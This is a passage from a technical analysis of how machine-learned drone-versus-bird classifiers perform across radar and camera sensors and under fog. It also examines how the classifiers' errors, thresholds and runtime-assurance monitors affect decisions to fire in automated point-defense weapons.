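| Small drone from behind cover | 30 m/s | 100 m | 3.3 s | 0.3 s |
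| Fixed-wing attack drone near a ship | 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 s | 10 s |

A single drone detected at 600 m leaves 25 times as much time to respond as the grenade does. That is enough for a person to look at a camera image and approve a shot, and the DIU's requirement includes a human in the loop.

The operator cannot use all of the 20 seconds, however. A quadcopter 35 cm across, seen from 600 m, spans about two arcminutes, only twice the finest detail that a person with normal eyesight can resolve. Without magnification, it looks like a dot and could be a bird. At 200 m it looks three times as large, but impact is then less than seven seconds away. The time available for a decision therefore depends on the camera as well as the radar. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute and still shot down a friendly jet, so extra seconds help only if the operator has something reliable to check.

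With ten drones, the gun has two of the 20 seconds for each target, or 1.7 if it must finish by the 100 m line. An operator who needs five seconds for each decision can approve fire on only three drones before that line. Elbit Systems' *Countering the Drone Threat, Everywhere* is sales material, but the arithmetic supports the concern it raises about attack drones appearing "suddenly and in large numbers".

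Automatic fire does not fully solve the problem either. If the gun needs two seconds to turn, aim and fire at each drone, ten drones take 20 seconds, and the last ones get through even without approvals. More guns would help with this, more operators would help with approvals, and earlier detection would help with both. According to ynet, Elbit says its wider set of counter-drone systems can detect and intercept threats at up to 2 km. At 30 m/s, detection at that distance leaves 63 seconds before the 100 m line, or about six per drone in a group of ten. An operator could also approve the whole group at once, which is faster, but then nobody checks each object.

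The lack-of-time argument therefore holds for groups of drones that arrive within seconds of each other, for a drone that emerges from behind trees or buildings at close range, and for a munition that is already falling. It is weak for one or two drones detected several hundred meters away, and for a slow attack drone that a ship's radar picks up at 5 km. It is weakest for a drone that hovers and watches from a distance, because a person usually has time to identify it. Designers would also have to drop the course test for a weapon to fire at that drone automatically.

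## How learned classifiers tell drones from birds

Software can tell a quadcopter from a gull flying at the same speed and heading by how the object moves over several seconds, the faint radar echoes from its rotors or wings, or its appearance on camera. Developers train the classifier in much the same way whichever of these it uses.

### From labeled examples to a threshold

A learned classifier is a formula that turns measurements of an object into a score, usually between 0 and 1. To train one, developers start with examples whose class they already know, such as radar tracks of birds and of drones they flew themselves. Training adjusts numbers in the formula, called parameters, in small steps so that known drones score closer to 1 and known birds closer to 0.

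White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023), in *Bird and micro-drone spectral width and classification*, tried a classifier simple enough to follow by hand. Its input is the width of the radar echo, meaning the range of frequencies over which the echo from the object's body spreads. Small drones usually return a narrower band than birds. If w is the width, the formula, known as logistic regression, is

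score = 1 / (1 + e^(bw − a))

If training sets a = 6 and b = 0.5 (invented values), an object of width 8 scores 0.88, one of width 12 scores 0.5, and one of width 16 scores 0.12. The training program finds such values by adding up a penalty over all the examples, normally −ln(score) for a drone and −ln(1 − score) for a bird, and moving a and b in whichever direction lowers the total. A drone that scores 0.88 adds 0.13 to the total, but a bird with the same score adds 2.1.

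Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the software labels an object a drone. At 0.5, this classifier labels everything narrower than 12 a drone. At 0.88, it labels only objects narrower than 8. With one input, a learned classifier amounts to a gate whose limit came from data, and an engineer can look that limit up. With larger models, nobody can tell from reading the parameters which objects will pass the threshold. YOLOv5m, an image detector that appears in the fog tests below, has about 21 million parameters.

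With a higher threshold, the software mislabels fewer birds as drones but misses more drones. *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) uses both 0.5 and 0.9 as example thresholds. Developers often settle the value by trial. Nine in ten objects that score 0.9 can be assumed to be drones only if someone has checked this on a mix of drones and birds like the one the system will encounter.

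Developers test the trained classifier on examples they kept out of training, because a model with millions of parameters can fit its training examples closely and still fail on others. A good test score is evidence only about the kinds of drone and bird in the data they collected.

### How the object moves over time

Besides speed and heading, software can use a track's successive positions to calculate acceleration, changes in height and the curvature of the path, and then the average and spread of each over several seconds. Ahmad and colleagues caution that these values also largely overlap between drones and birds, so a classifier that relies on them alone may perform relatively poorly.

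Longer flight patterns can be more distinctive. A drone on a programmed route often flies between fixed waypoints, while a bird is more likely to swoop. But the radar has to track a small, agile object long enough for the pattern to appear. A drone steered by hand toward a tank may not produce one.

Tracks are still attractive because they remain available at distances where other evidence has faded. In *Tracking and Classification of Drones and Birds at a Far Distance*, Mehta, Bolic and colleagues (2021) proposed using them beyond 500 m, where cameras, microphones and micro-Doppler no longer work, and reported very good accuracy from an initial experiment and simulation. The range of those other methods depends on the equipment. For example, Ahmad and colleagues show clear rotor echoes from a 3.5 kg quadcopter 1.5 to 2 km from a Thales radar.

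More recent work tries to cope with poor tracks. An ordinary two-class network divides its score between "drone" and "bird" even when the data are nearly worthless. An evidential network instead outputs an amount of evidence for each class, E₁ and E₂, and in the standard version it assigns each class a belief of

belief = E / (E₁ + E₂ + 2)

The remainder, 2/(E₁ + E₂ + 2), stays uncommitted. Evidence of 8 for a drone and 0 for a bird gives a belief of 0.8 in "drone" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Evidence of 0.5 for a drone and 0 for a bird gives a belief of 0.2 and leaves 0.8 uncommitted.

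Li, Rosamilia and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Trustworthy Inference for UAV/Bird Classification Under Track Data Imprecision*, apply such a network to the motion and radar cross-section of short track segments. They run two versions with different preferences and merge the outputs with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining partial evidence, then merge the results over successive stretches of time.

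In an example with invented values, one output gives 0.6 to "drone" and 0.1 to "bird" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted, while a second gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The basic rule multiplies each value from the first output by each value from the second. The products that support "drone" are 0.6 × 0.5, 0.6 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.5, which add up to 0.63. Those that support "bird" add up to 0.11, and 0.09 stays uncommitted. The remaining 0.17 comes from pairs that contradict each other, so the rule discards it and scales up the rest to total 1, which gives 0.76 for "drone", 0.13 for "bird" and 0.11 uncommitted.

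On real radar tracks, the method by Li and colleagues was more accurate and reliable than some leading alternatives. The uncommitted share of belief could be useful in a weapon, since "too little data so far" calls for a different response from "probably a bird". However, the basic combination rule assumes independent sources, and two networks that process the same track are not independent, so their agreement can make the combined belief look stronger than the data justify.

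### Echoes from rotor blades

Micro-Doppler gives a classifier something that a speed measurement lacks. A radar wave that bounces off an approaching object comes back at a slightly higher frequency. The shift is

f = 2v/λ

where v is the object's speed toward the radar and λ is the wavelength. A 10 GHz radar has a wavelength of 3 cm, so a drone's body approaching at 15 m/s shifts the echo by 1,000 Hz.

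A drone's blades move much faster than its body. A 12 cm blade turning at 6,000 revolutions per minute, or 100 per second, has a tip speed of 2π × 0.12 × 100, or about 75 m/s. One side of the rotor moves toward the radar while the other moves away, so the blades spread the echo by about 5,000 Hz in each direction. With the strong return from the body at 1,000 Hz, the drone's echo runs from about −4,000 to +6,000 Hz. A bird's wingtip moving at 5 m/s relative to its body spreads the echo by only about 330 Hz.

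Software cuts the received radar signal into short slices, calculates the frequencies in each, and lays the slices side by side to form a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A drone's rotors show up as lines or bands on both sides of the return from its body. A convolutional neural network, a type of model developed for images, applies many small filters across the spectrogram. Training adjusts these filters until they respond to patterns that distinguish drones from birds.

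A radar can lose the blades' signal for several reasons, most importantly because blades reflect little. According to Ahmad and colleagues, their echo can be 15 to 20 decibels weaker than the body's, or a thirtieth to a hundredth of its strength. Detection range scales with the fourth root of echo strength, so the radar loses the blades at roughly 30 to 40 percent of the distance at which it loses the body. If it can just detect the body at 3 km, it loses the blades somewhere between 950 m and 1.3 km. Plastic or carbon blades reflect even less, and guards can hide the blades.

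A longer wavelength also makes it harder to tell drones from birds. Many drone-surveillance radars work in the L-band, at 1 to 2 GHz. At 1.25 GHz the wavelength is 24 cm, and the rotor in the example spreads the echo's frequency by only about 630 Hz. A 6 cm blade, as on a very small quadcopter, is a quarter of that wavelength and tends to reflect poorly.

The radar also needs enough time on the target (dwell time). To separate two frequencies, it must collect the echo for at least about one second divided by the gap between them in hertz. A two-bladed rotor turning 100 times a second repeats its pattern 200 times a second, which produces lines 200 Hz apart, so the radar needs at least 5 milliseconds. A radar that turns 90 times a minute, as the Phalanx search radar does, with a beam 2 degrees wide (an assumed figure), illuminates an object for only about 3.7 milliseconds per turn, so the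 lines would merge. A staring radar avoids this problem because it covers its whole sector continuously.

The viewing angle also matters, because only motion toward or away from the radar shifts the frequency. A quadcopter's blades turn in a roughly horizontal plane, so a radar looking up at 60 degrees measures only half the tip speed, and one directly below a level drone measures almost none. The method therefore works poorly on a drone hovering over a tank. It also works poorly on a propeller-driven attack drone flying straight at the radar, because the blades move across the line of sight.

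In towns, other machines also cause problems because they produce micro-Doppler of their own. Ahmad and colleagues list air-conditioning units, generators and roof fans as examples.

### What the radar experiments found

*Experimental analysis of micro doppler characteristics of drones* (2022) reported results typical of the older literature, using a 10 GHz radar. A support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates the classes, distinguished drones from birds with 96% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 85% when the classifier had to distinguish five classes of individual drones and birds.

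White and colleagues set a harder task, using a commercial L-band staring radar that looked over the city of Birmingham and flying two small quadcopters, the 249 g DJI Mini 2 and the 895 g Mavic 3. Their blades measured 60 and 110 mm, so rotor echoes were often too weak to use. The researchers had no independent record of which tracks were birds, so they labeled tracks that lasted more than 38 seconds by looking at the spectrograms.

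The echo-width feature gave 83% accuracy on tracks that contained a single drone or bird. Accuracy fell by up to about 18 points on the larger set, which included tracks with other birds nearby, because the radar's broad beams mixed those birds' echoes with the target's. For the larger set, the team used AlexNet, a neural network already trained on ordinary photographs, and retrained only its final layers. Each input picture covered about 5.5 seconds.

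The team tested the network on 957 pictures from 62 flights kept out of training. Over nine training runs, accuracy ranged from 88.6% to 91.1%, with a median of 89%. The network correctly classified about 91% of the drone pictures and 86% of the bird pictures, so it misclassified about one in seven bird pictures as drones.

That is a good result for drones without clear rotor echoes, but two features of the data may have inflated it. The team left out tracks that they could not confidently identify as birds, but a weapon would have to handle those too. Also, all but three of the drone flights were within 2 km of the radar, while the birds were spread over its whole coverage. Echoes weaken with distance, so the network could have learned partly to separate near objects from far ones.

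Good labeled data are scarce, so many studies generate their own. Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *AirGuard*, trained and tested a network on 237,600 generated pictures. Half of the network's input is the micro-Doppler spectrum, and the other half is a range profile, which records how the echo is distributed along the line of sight and so roughly outlines the object's length and structure. The results come from simulation, in which the designers chose how birds fly and how noisy the radar is. *MIMO OFDM-Enabled ISAC for Low-Altitude Non-Cooperative UAV Surveillance* (2026), a survey of research on using mobile-network signals as radar, describes work that got around this limitation by using 5G signals to collect real echoes from drones and birds. It also describes simulated drone signatures that closely matched measured ones, which would make generated training data more trustworthy.

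### Cameras, fog and very small images

An image detector has to locate the drone in the picture as well as label it. Most detectors in this field belong to the YOLO family of neural networks, which draw boxes around objects in a single pass and give each box a class and a confidence score. The usual measure of accuracy is mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of real drones that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, across all score thresholds. A perfect mAP is 1. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by at least a set proportion, often 50%.

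The basic difficulty is that a distant drone covers very few pixels. Suppose a camera has a 10-degree field of view and produces a picture 1,920 pixels wide. At 600 m, the picture spans about 105 m, so a quadcopter 35 cm across is about six pixels wide. Many detectors first shrink the picture to 640 pixels wide, which reduces the quadcopter to about two pixels.

Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti (2025), in *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation*, describe their top-three entry in a competition to find drones in videos that also contained birds. They ran the detector on the full picture and on four overlapping sections, which lost less detail when shrunk. This raised the average mAP on seven validation videos from 0.55 to 0.74. Scores for individual videos ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

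Using sections lowered the score on one video from 0.74 to 0.50. Its background was a hillside whose distant rocks and plants looked so much like small drones that the researchers occasionally mistook them for drones when checking cropped images. The researchers also tried adding a second classifier, which removed many false detections but discarded so many real drones that overall performance declined. The final system used a threshold of 0.375, which they chose by experiment.

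The validation scores may be somewhat too high, because the team moved videos between the training and validation sets partly in response to how well the model did. Some of the competition videos contain direct sun glare, but the team did not measure its effect separately.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to daytime and night-time videos of drones. It compared a detector trained only on clear pictures with one trained on an equal mix of clear and foggy pictures, scoring both with a strict version of mAP that averages over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

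| Condition | Trained on clear pictures | Trained on clear and foggy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Lightest fog | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Fifth level | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Thickest fog | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The first detector's score fell by a third in the lightest fog and by 96% in the thickest. It mostly stopped detecting the drones, but the boxes it still drew remained accurate. Training on fog helped a great deal in moderate fog but little in the thickest.

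The 96% figure depends on how the researchers made the fog. It was thickest at the center of the picture, where the drones usually were because an operator kept the camera pointed at them. In a check with even fog of the same average density, the score fell to 0.114, a loss of about 80%. The fog levels also can't be converted to meters of visibility, because the fog formula used the distance from the center of the picture instead of the drone's real distance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that performance collapses between clear air and moderate fog, but only weak evidence about the weather in which a particular camera would fail.

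Training on fog also raised the share of detections that were false in clear pictures from about 3% to 5%, which matters more for a weapon than the small fall in the overall score. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) also found that detectors trained only on clear pictures were the weakest and least stable in fog. Cleaning up the foggy pictures first, a common alternative, improved stability less once the training data included fog.

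Rain and motion blur similarly reduce accuracy. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite earlier tests of the same detector by Munir and colleagues, in which the more lenient mAP fell from 0.956 to 0.479 in simulated torrential rain and to 0.219 with heavy motion blur. A camera on a moving vehicle or rolling ship has to deal with blur even in good weather.

The fog experiment reveals little about distant drones because only 27 of its roughly 280,000 labeled drone images were under 10 pixels in size. Levy Birkental and colleagues point to infrared data for distant drones. The best tracking software scored 68% on one infrared collection but 36% on another with far more tiny drones and more complex urban backgrounds.

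Infrared cameras work at night, and a drone's warm motors and battery can stand out against a cold sky. Birds are warm too, and *EGD-YOLO* (2025) cites the overlap between the heat profiles of drones and birds as a reason to combine infrared with ordinary video. In the same 2025 competition, *SpectraSentinel* (2025) compared ways of combining the two inside a neural network and got scores from 0.78 to 0.84, depending on where the network merged them.

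### Combining radar and camera

Radar measures distance and speed well and works in fog and darkness, while a camera records shape. In a common arrangement, the radar detects an object and directs a camera with a narrow field of view toward it. Software can then combine the data from both sensors in one network, or classify each sensor's data separately and combine the results.

*A Deep Learning Approach for Drone Detection and Classification* describes a system in which one network extracted features from radar tracks, another extracted features from pictures, and a joint network used both to classify the object. It correctly classified 98% of drones and 94% of birds in data from several field trials at different times of year. Combining the sensors helped most where one alone was unreliable.

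Nucum (2025), in *Machine learning classification of drones, birds, and bird-like drones*, a Mississippi State University thesis, combines the outputs of radar and image classifiers. He trained several radar classifiers on simulated micro-Doppler signatures of quadcopters, birds and drones built to resemble birds, and adapted a YOLO detector to recognize drones and birds in pictures. To test the combined system, he collected real spectrograms and images of all three kinds of object. The bird-like drones make the test harder because they may fool both the radar and the image classifiers.

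How the software combines the radar and camera classifications matters as much as the accuracy of each. Suppose each sensor's classifier recognizes 90% of drones and mistakes 5% of birds for drones, and that their errors are independent. If the software requires both to classify an object as a drone, it recognizes 81% of drones and mistakes 0.25% of birds for drones. If it requires only one, it recognizes 99% of drones but mistakes almost 10% of birds for drones.

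Laroca and colleagues describe an earlier system in which insects and clouds caused most of the cameras' false detections. Requiring two sensors to agree greatly reduced these false detections, but in fog, requiring the camera to agree makes the system miss most drones. The sensors' errors are also not fully independent, since a small, distant object gives both a weak echo and a blurred picture.

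### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Source | Sensor | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experimental analysis of micro doppler characteristics of drones* | 10 GHz radar | Drones and birds | 96% accuracy, or 85% with five classes |
| White and colleagues | L-band staring radar | Tracks with one object | 83% accuracy |
| White and colleagues | L-band staring radar | 957 pictures, often with several objects | 89% accuracy |
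| Ahmad and colleagues | L-band staring radar | Over 55,000 tracks from 25 recordings | 97% accuracy |
| *A Deep Learning Approach for Drone Detection and Classification* | Radar and camera | Field trials | 98% of drones and 94% of birds |
| Laroca and colleagues | Camera | 7 videos | mAP of 0.74 |
| Levy Birkental and colleagues | Camera | 91 videos in clear air | mAP of 0.57 or 0.96 |

The two values in the last row come from the same detector and the same pictures. The lower one is scored with the strict overlap requirement, and the higher one with a requirement of only 50% overlap. The table does not show that the camera in the last row is worse than the radar in the first, or that radar classifiers improved from 89% to 97%.

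The radar figures come from different kinds of test data. White and colleagues used pictures that each covered about 5.5 seconds, with nearly equal numbers of drones and birds. Ahmad and colleagues used tens of thousands of tracks, only a few of which were drones. High accuracy is easy to achieve when drones are that rare. If one track in 8,000 is a drone, software that labels every track harmless is more than 99.98% accurate but never finds the drone.

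Test results also depend on the choice of drones and distances. A 10 kg drone at 1 km is far easier to recognize than a 249 g one at 3 km, and a test can contain any mixture of the two. Some figures don't describe the equipment that the study is about. *Vision Transformer model for classification of aerial targets using non-coherent X-band radar*, a University of Oklahoma thesis, reports classification results from a benchmark and uses none of its own radar's measurements to train or test the classifier.

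### What a user needs to know

Radar operators care about how often the radar will raise a false alarm and how soon it will recognize a real drone. Ahmad and colleagues propose measuring both directly. Their most useful measure is the number of false alarms per hour, because it accounts for how many harmless objects are in view. At six sites in Britain and France, a single Thales radar formed between about 6,500 and 11,200 tracks an hour on average. If only 0.1% of 8,000 tracks an hour set off a false alarm, operators get eight false alarms an hour.

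Their own example shows that accuracy is a poor measure of this. They ran an experimental classifier, not the one in the Thales product, on about four hours of recordings with drones up to 7.5 km away.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% |
| Share of a drone's radar updates labeled "drone" | 83% |
| Drones labeled "drone" at least once | 98% |
| Average delay before the first correct label | 9.15 s |
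| False alarms | 3.4 per hour |

Customers often ask for no more than one false alarm a day, or one in several days or weeks. In 2023, Ahmad and colleagues considered this unrealistic for radar alone in built-up or semi-rural areas if it also had to recognize very small drones. They thought a system with several sensors could meet the requirement.

The delay matters just as much at close range. A drone flying at 30 m/s covers about 275 m during the 9.15-second delay. In the Defense Innovation Unit's scenario, the delay would use up more than half of the 17 seconds available. A radar built for close defense could be faster, but its classifier would then have less data for each classification.

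A developer can remove brief errors by requiring several "drone" labels in a row before the system raises an alarm, but this delays the alarm. The requirement does little about a bird that resembles a drone throughout its flight, because the classifier keeps mislabeling it.

Scores also fluctuate while a radar follows a single object. When Ahmad and colleagues ran three classifiers on one flight of the 3.5 kg quadcopter, all three scores varied with the quality of the measurements. Reports should therefore give the spread of the scores as well as their average. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for each site and recording, since an average over many sites can hide one with far too many false alarms.

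Users also need the results broken down by signal strength. In one study's recordings, the share of a drone's updates that the classifier labeled correctly fell substantially as the echo weakened relative to the noise. Engineers can use this relationship to estimate the distance at which the radar can recognize a given drone, which may be much shorter than the distance at which it can first detect the drone.

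## Where a classifier can sit between detection and firing

The effect of a classifier's mistake depends on where designers connect its output. A classifier that mistakes a gull for a drone may only put a useless box on an operator's screen, or it may start a burst of gunfire. Designers can use the output to alert an operator, rank targets, stop an engagement that the existing rules would start, or allow one that those rules would block.

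### Four roles

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what releases fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | Radar tracks or camera pictures | An alert or a box on a screen | The operator |
| Ranking | Tracks that already qualify as targets | An order of engagement | The rules in automatic mode, otherwise the operator |
| Veto | Tracks that have passed the existing gates | "Continue" or "stop" | The rules, unless the classifier stops them |
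| Permission | Tracks inside gates widened to admit slow objects | "Cleared" or "not cleared" | The rules and the classifier together |

The Defense Innovation Unit's project for remotely operated gun mounts is an example of cueing, because a person still has to approve the shot. A radar classifier that directs a camera toward an object for someone to check has the same role. The operator makes the decision in both cases, but an operator who looks only at alerts will never look at a drone that the software labeled a bird. Cueing can also show operators which objects and people they may not target, as Athena AI does, an Australian tool described in *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022).

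Ranking matters because a gun can engage only one target at a time. If each engagement takes two seconds and the classifier ranks a piece of falling wreckage first, the gun may not have time to engage the last drone in a group. Designers could limit the effect of such errors by sorting targets by time to impact and using the classifier only to choose between objects due to arrive at nearly the same moment.

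Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, develop an argument for the veto, though for a different kind of weapon. They propose software that can only abort a strike a person has ordered, for example when a missile's seeker unexpectedly detects a Red Cross symbol at the target. They contrast it with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which would judge whether a proposed attack complies with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Software that only stops attacks needs a much shorter list of constraints and less interpretation.

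*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that Arkin's governor can apply its rules only after it has classified the situation correctly. The same objection applies to a veto. A point defense has a further problem, because holding fire may let a missile hit the ship, whereas aborting a strike usually leaves a building standing.

### What a veto and a permission can change

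Let R be the set of objects that the existing rules would engage, and C the set that the classifier calls threats. With a veto, the weapon engages only objects in both sets:

R ∩ C

Everything in this set is also in R, so a veto can shrink the engagement envelope but never enlarge it.

For the permission role, designers first widen the gates. Call the wider set W. It contains everything in R plus the slow objects that the old minimum speed kept out. The weapon then engages

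W ∩ C

which can include objects outside R. The table applies both formulas to the invented gates used earlier, with the minimum speed at 100 m/s for R and 5 m/s for W.

| Object heading for the ship | Speed | In R | In W | Classifier's label | Veto | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 300 m/s | Yes | Yes | Threat | Fire | Fire |
| Missile, mislabeled | 300 m/s | Yes | Yes | Harmless | Hold | Hold |
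| Quadcopter | 15 m/s | No | Yes | Threat | Hold | Fire |
| Gull | 15 m/s | No | Yes | Harmless | Hold | Hold |
| Gull, mislabeled | 15 m/s | No | Yes | Threat | Hold | Fire |

A veto does not help against quadcopters, because none are in R. It can prevent shots at fast objects that resemble missiles, such as a friendly jet. Only the permission role lets the weapon fire at a quadcopter, but it also lets the weapon fire at a gull mislabeled as one.

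The word "veto" can therefore mislead. Suppose a maker lowers the minimum speed and in the same update adds a classifier that can only stop engagements. The weapon now engages W ∩ C, so the classifier has the permission role, even though someone could call it a veto. If no one would switch the weapon on with the new gates and no classifier, automatic fire depends on the classifier being right.

Even then, W ∩ C never extends beyond W, so an engineer can look up W's outer limits and know that the weapon won't fire on anything outside them, however badly the classifier performs. Inside W, what the weapon fires on depends on the classifier's error rates.

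### How many clearances are right

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless objects that the classifier labels as threats. As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 harmless tracks, mostly birds, enter W each day along with one hostile drone. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier wrongly clears 20 objects for fire each day. If it recognizes the drone 95% of the time, it also makes 0.95 correct clearances a day on average, so about 1 in 22 clearances (0.95/20.95) is correct.

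If the false-positive rate is cut to 0.1%, the classifier makes two wrong clearances a day, and about one clearance in three is correct. For nine in ten to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.005%, or one error in 19,000 harmless objects.

The result also depends heavily on how many drones there are:

| Hostile drones that day | Share of clearances that are right, at 1% | At 0.1% |
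|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 32% |
| 50 | 70% | 96% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. Most of its clearances to fire are right during a mass attack, but a ship may spend months at sea without being attacked, and any clearance in that time is wrong because no target is hostile.

Real classifiers can do better than 0.1%, at least on some data. Ahmad and colleagues tested an experimental classifier that raised 0.03 false alarms per 100 tracks. At that rate, 0.03%, there would be 0.6 wrong clearances a day in this example. But their radar followed everything within 7.5 km, and some of those tracks were probably easy to reject. The rate could be much higher among the objects in W, which are low, slow and heading for the weapon.

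It also matters whether a quoted error rate applies to a whole track or to a single label. That radar updates about every 0.27 seconds, so a gull in view for 27 seconds gets 100 labels. If each label had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the gull would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong label. Successive labels are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 0.1%.

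### Setting the threshold

In the veto role, the serious error is rejecting a real threat. A classifier with a 2% chance of rejecting a missile would stop the weapon from firing at about 1 in 50 of the missiles that the rules would have engaged. Whether the veto prevents enough wrong shots to make up for this depends on how many there would have been without it.

In 2003, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. A veto that rejected 2% of missiles and stopped 90% of shots at friendly aircraft (again invented rates) would on average have blocked 0.18 of the nine missile engagements and prevented 1.8 of the two mistaken ones. That looks like a good trade, but the 90% is probably too high because Patriot's software had already classified those two aircraft as missile-like. On a ship with no friendly aircraft nearby, the same veto would block the same share of missile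 engagements and prevent almost no shots at friendly aircraft.

The costs of the two errors can be turned into a threshold. Let F be the cost of firing at a harmless object, M the cost of not firing at a threat, and p the probability that the object is a threat. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Firing is the cheaper choice when

p > F/(F + M)

If missing a missile is 99 times as bad as firing a burst over empty sea, the weapon should fire at anything with more than a 1% chance of being a missile. If firing a burst over a town is nine times as bad as letting a camera drone escape, the weapon should fire only when the chance that the target is a drone exceeds 90%. One classifier may therefore need several thresholds, depending on the place and the type of threat.

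The probability p has to be calculated with Bayes' rule, not read from the classifier's score. The odds that a cleared object is a threat equal the odds before classification multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. In the example, these are 1/2,000 and 0.95/0.01, which gives odds of 0.0475, or the same probability of 1 in 22 as before.

*Distinguishing Aerial Intruders from Trajectory Data* (2021) builds such prior odds into a detector that tells birds from drones by their velocity. In one simulated example, it settled on the correct answer after 12 time steps. The detector picks whichever class is more probable, which minimizes the number of errors but treats a wasted burst and a damaged ship as equally bad. A weapon's designers would have to weight each error by its severity. With 20 wrong clearances for every 0.95 right ones, firing on the classifier's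 label makes sense only if missing a drone is more than about 21 times as bad as a wrongful burst.

Engineers in other fields also weigh misses and false alarms by their consequences. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) compares elevator doors with Auto GCAS, a system on the F-16 that takes over when the jet is about to hit the ground. An elevator should almost never miss a person in the doorway, and reopening the doors needlessly does little harm. Auto GCAS had to have very few false alarms, because one pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would make pilots turn it off. Likewise, a crew whose gun fires at gulls might leave automatic mode off and lose its protection against missiles.

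Thresholds could also vary within one radar's view. Ahmad and colleagues suggest raising them near major roads and around large flocks of birds. They warn that wrong assumptions about the surroundings would make the classifier worse, and that an adversary could exploit them.

### Fixed limits around the learned part

Designers can confine a classifier to the cases where the old rules fail. In the example, objects faster than 100 m/s would go through the old gates alone, and only slower ones would also need the classifier's clearance. The weapon would then engage

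R ∪ (W ∩ C)

The weapon now fires at the mislabeled missile in the table, because the classifier doesn't affect the decision to fire at it. The weapon also doesn't wait several seconds for a label when a missile is nine seconds away. It still fires at the mislabeled gull, and it does no extra check on a friendly jet.

Auto GCAS has comparable limits. Hobbs and colleagues list conditions in which it must not take over, including very low speed, landing, aerial refueling and failure of a subsystem it relies on. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last, and this order was critical to its acceptance.

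Limiting when and in which directions the weapon can fire reduces errors without a better classifier. If the 2,000 harmless tracks arrive evenly over the day and from all directions, only about 21 fall within any given hour and 90-degree sector. At a 1% false-positive rate, that gives 0.2 wrong clearances instead of 20. The weapon can then engage the drone only if it arrives in that hour and sector, so such limits suit a crew that has some warning.

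The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the American policy on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and otherwise to stop or seek the operator's input.

Another option is to check the classifier while it runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this because testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes Simplex as a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches to the safe controller when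 danger approaches.

In a point defense, the monitor could check whether the echo is strong enough, the track is long enough and both sensors are still sending plausible data. If any check failed, the weapon would ignore the classifier and return to the old gates.

The method is harder to apply to weapons than to cars. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design in which a learned system drives while a simpler program looks for obstacles in laser measurements. Geometry determines which obstacles the program is certain to detect, given their height and distance. If the program detects an obstacle that the learned system missed, the car makes a full stop.

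The proof of safety assumes that some safe action is always available. A car can nearly always stop safely, but a ship under attack may have no safe action. If the monitor rejects the classifier, returning to R leaves the ship open to drones, and firing at everything in W would mean firing at gulls too. The most sensible fallback is probably to keep the old gates for fast objects and hand slow ones to the operator, but a large group of drones would overwhelm the operator.

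The car's simple program also checks only that an obstacle exists, which is enough because the car must avoid any obstacle. A point defense must identify the object, and no simple geometric test separates a quadcopter from a gull. Safety standards normally bar the safety layer from using learned outputs that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues prove that it can use some of them, such as the position of lane markings, under stated conditions. In the permission role, however, the firing decision depends on the learned label itself.

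Runtime checks are better suited to judging the consequences of a shot. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one case study, neural networks steering groups of F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. The checks work because software can calculate where an aircraft will be in a few seconds. Software can also calculate whether a line of fire crosses a neighboring ship, provided it knows where that ship is. Such a check might have prevented the death aboard USS Iwo Jima in 1989, and it works the same way whether the target is a missile or a gull that the classifier has mislabeled.

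Designers must also decide when control returns to the classifier. If it returns as soon as the echo improves, a weapon following a bird at the edge of its range may switch back and forth between the classifier and the backup several times. Hobbs and colleagues call the alternative a latched design, which keeps the backup in control until, for example, an operator resets it. This is easier for a crew to follow, but it leaves the weapon without drone recognition for longer.

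Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job, because it adds cost and more parts that can fail. By that standard, fast missiles don't justify a classifier with a monitor around it, since the old gates already handle them.

### Frozen and updated models

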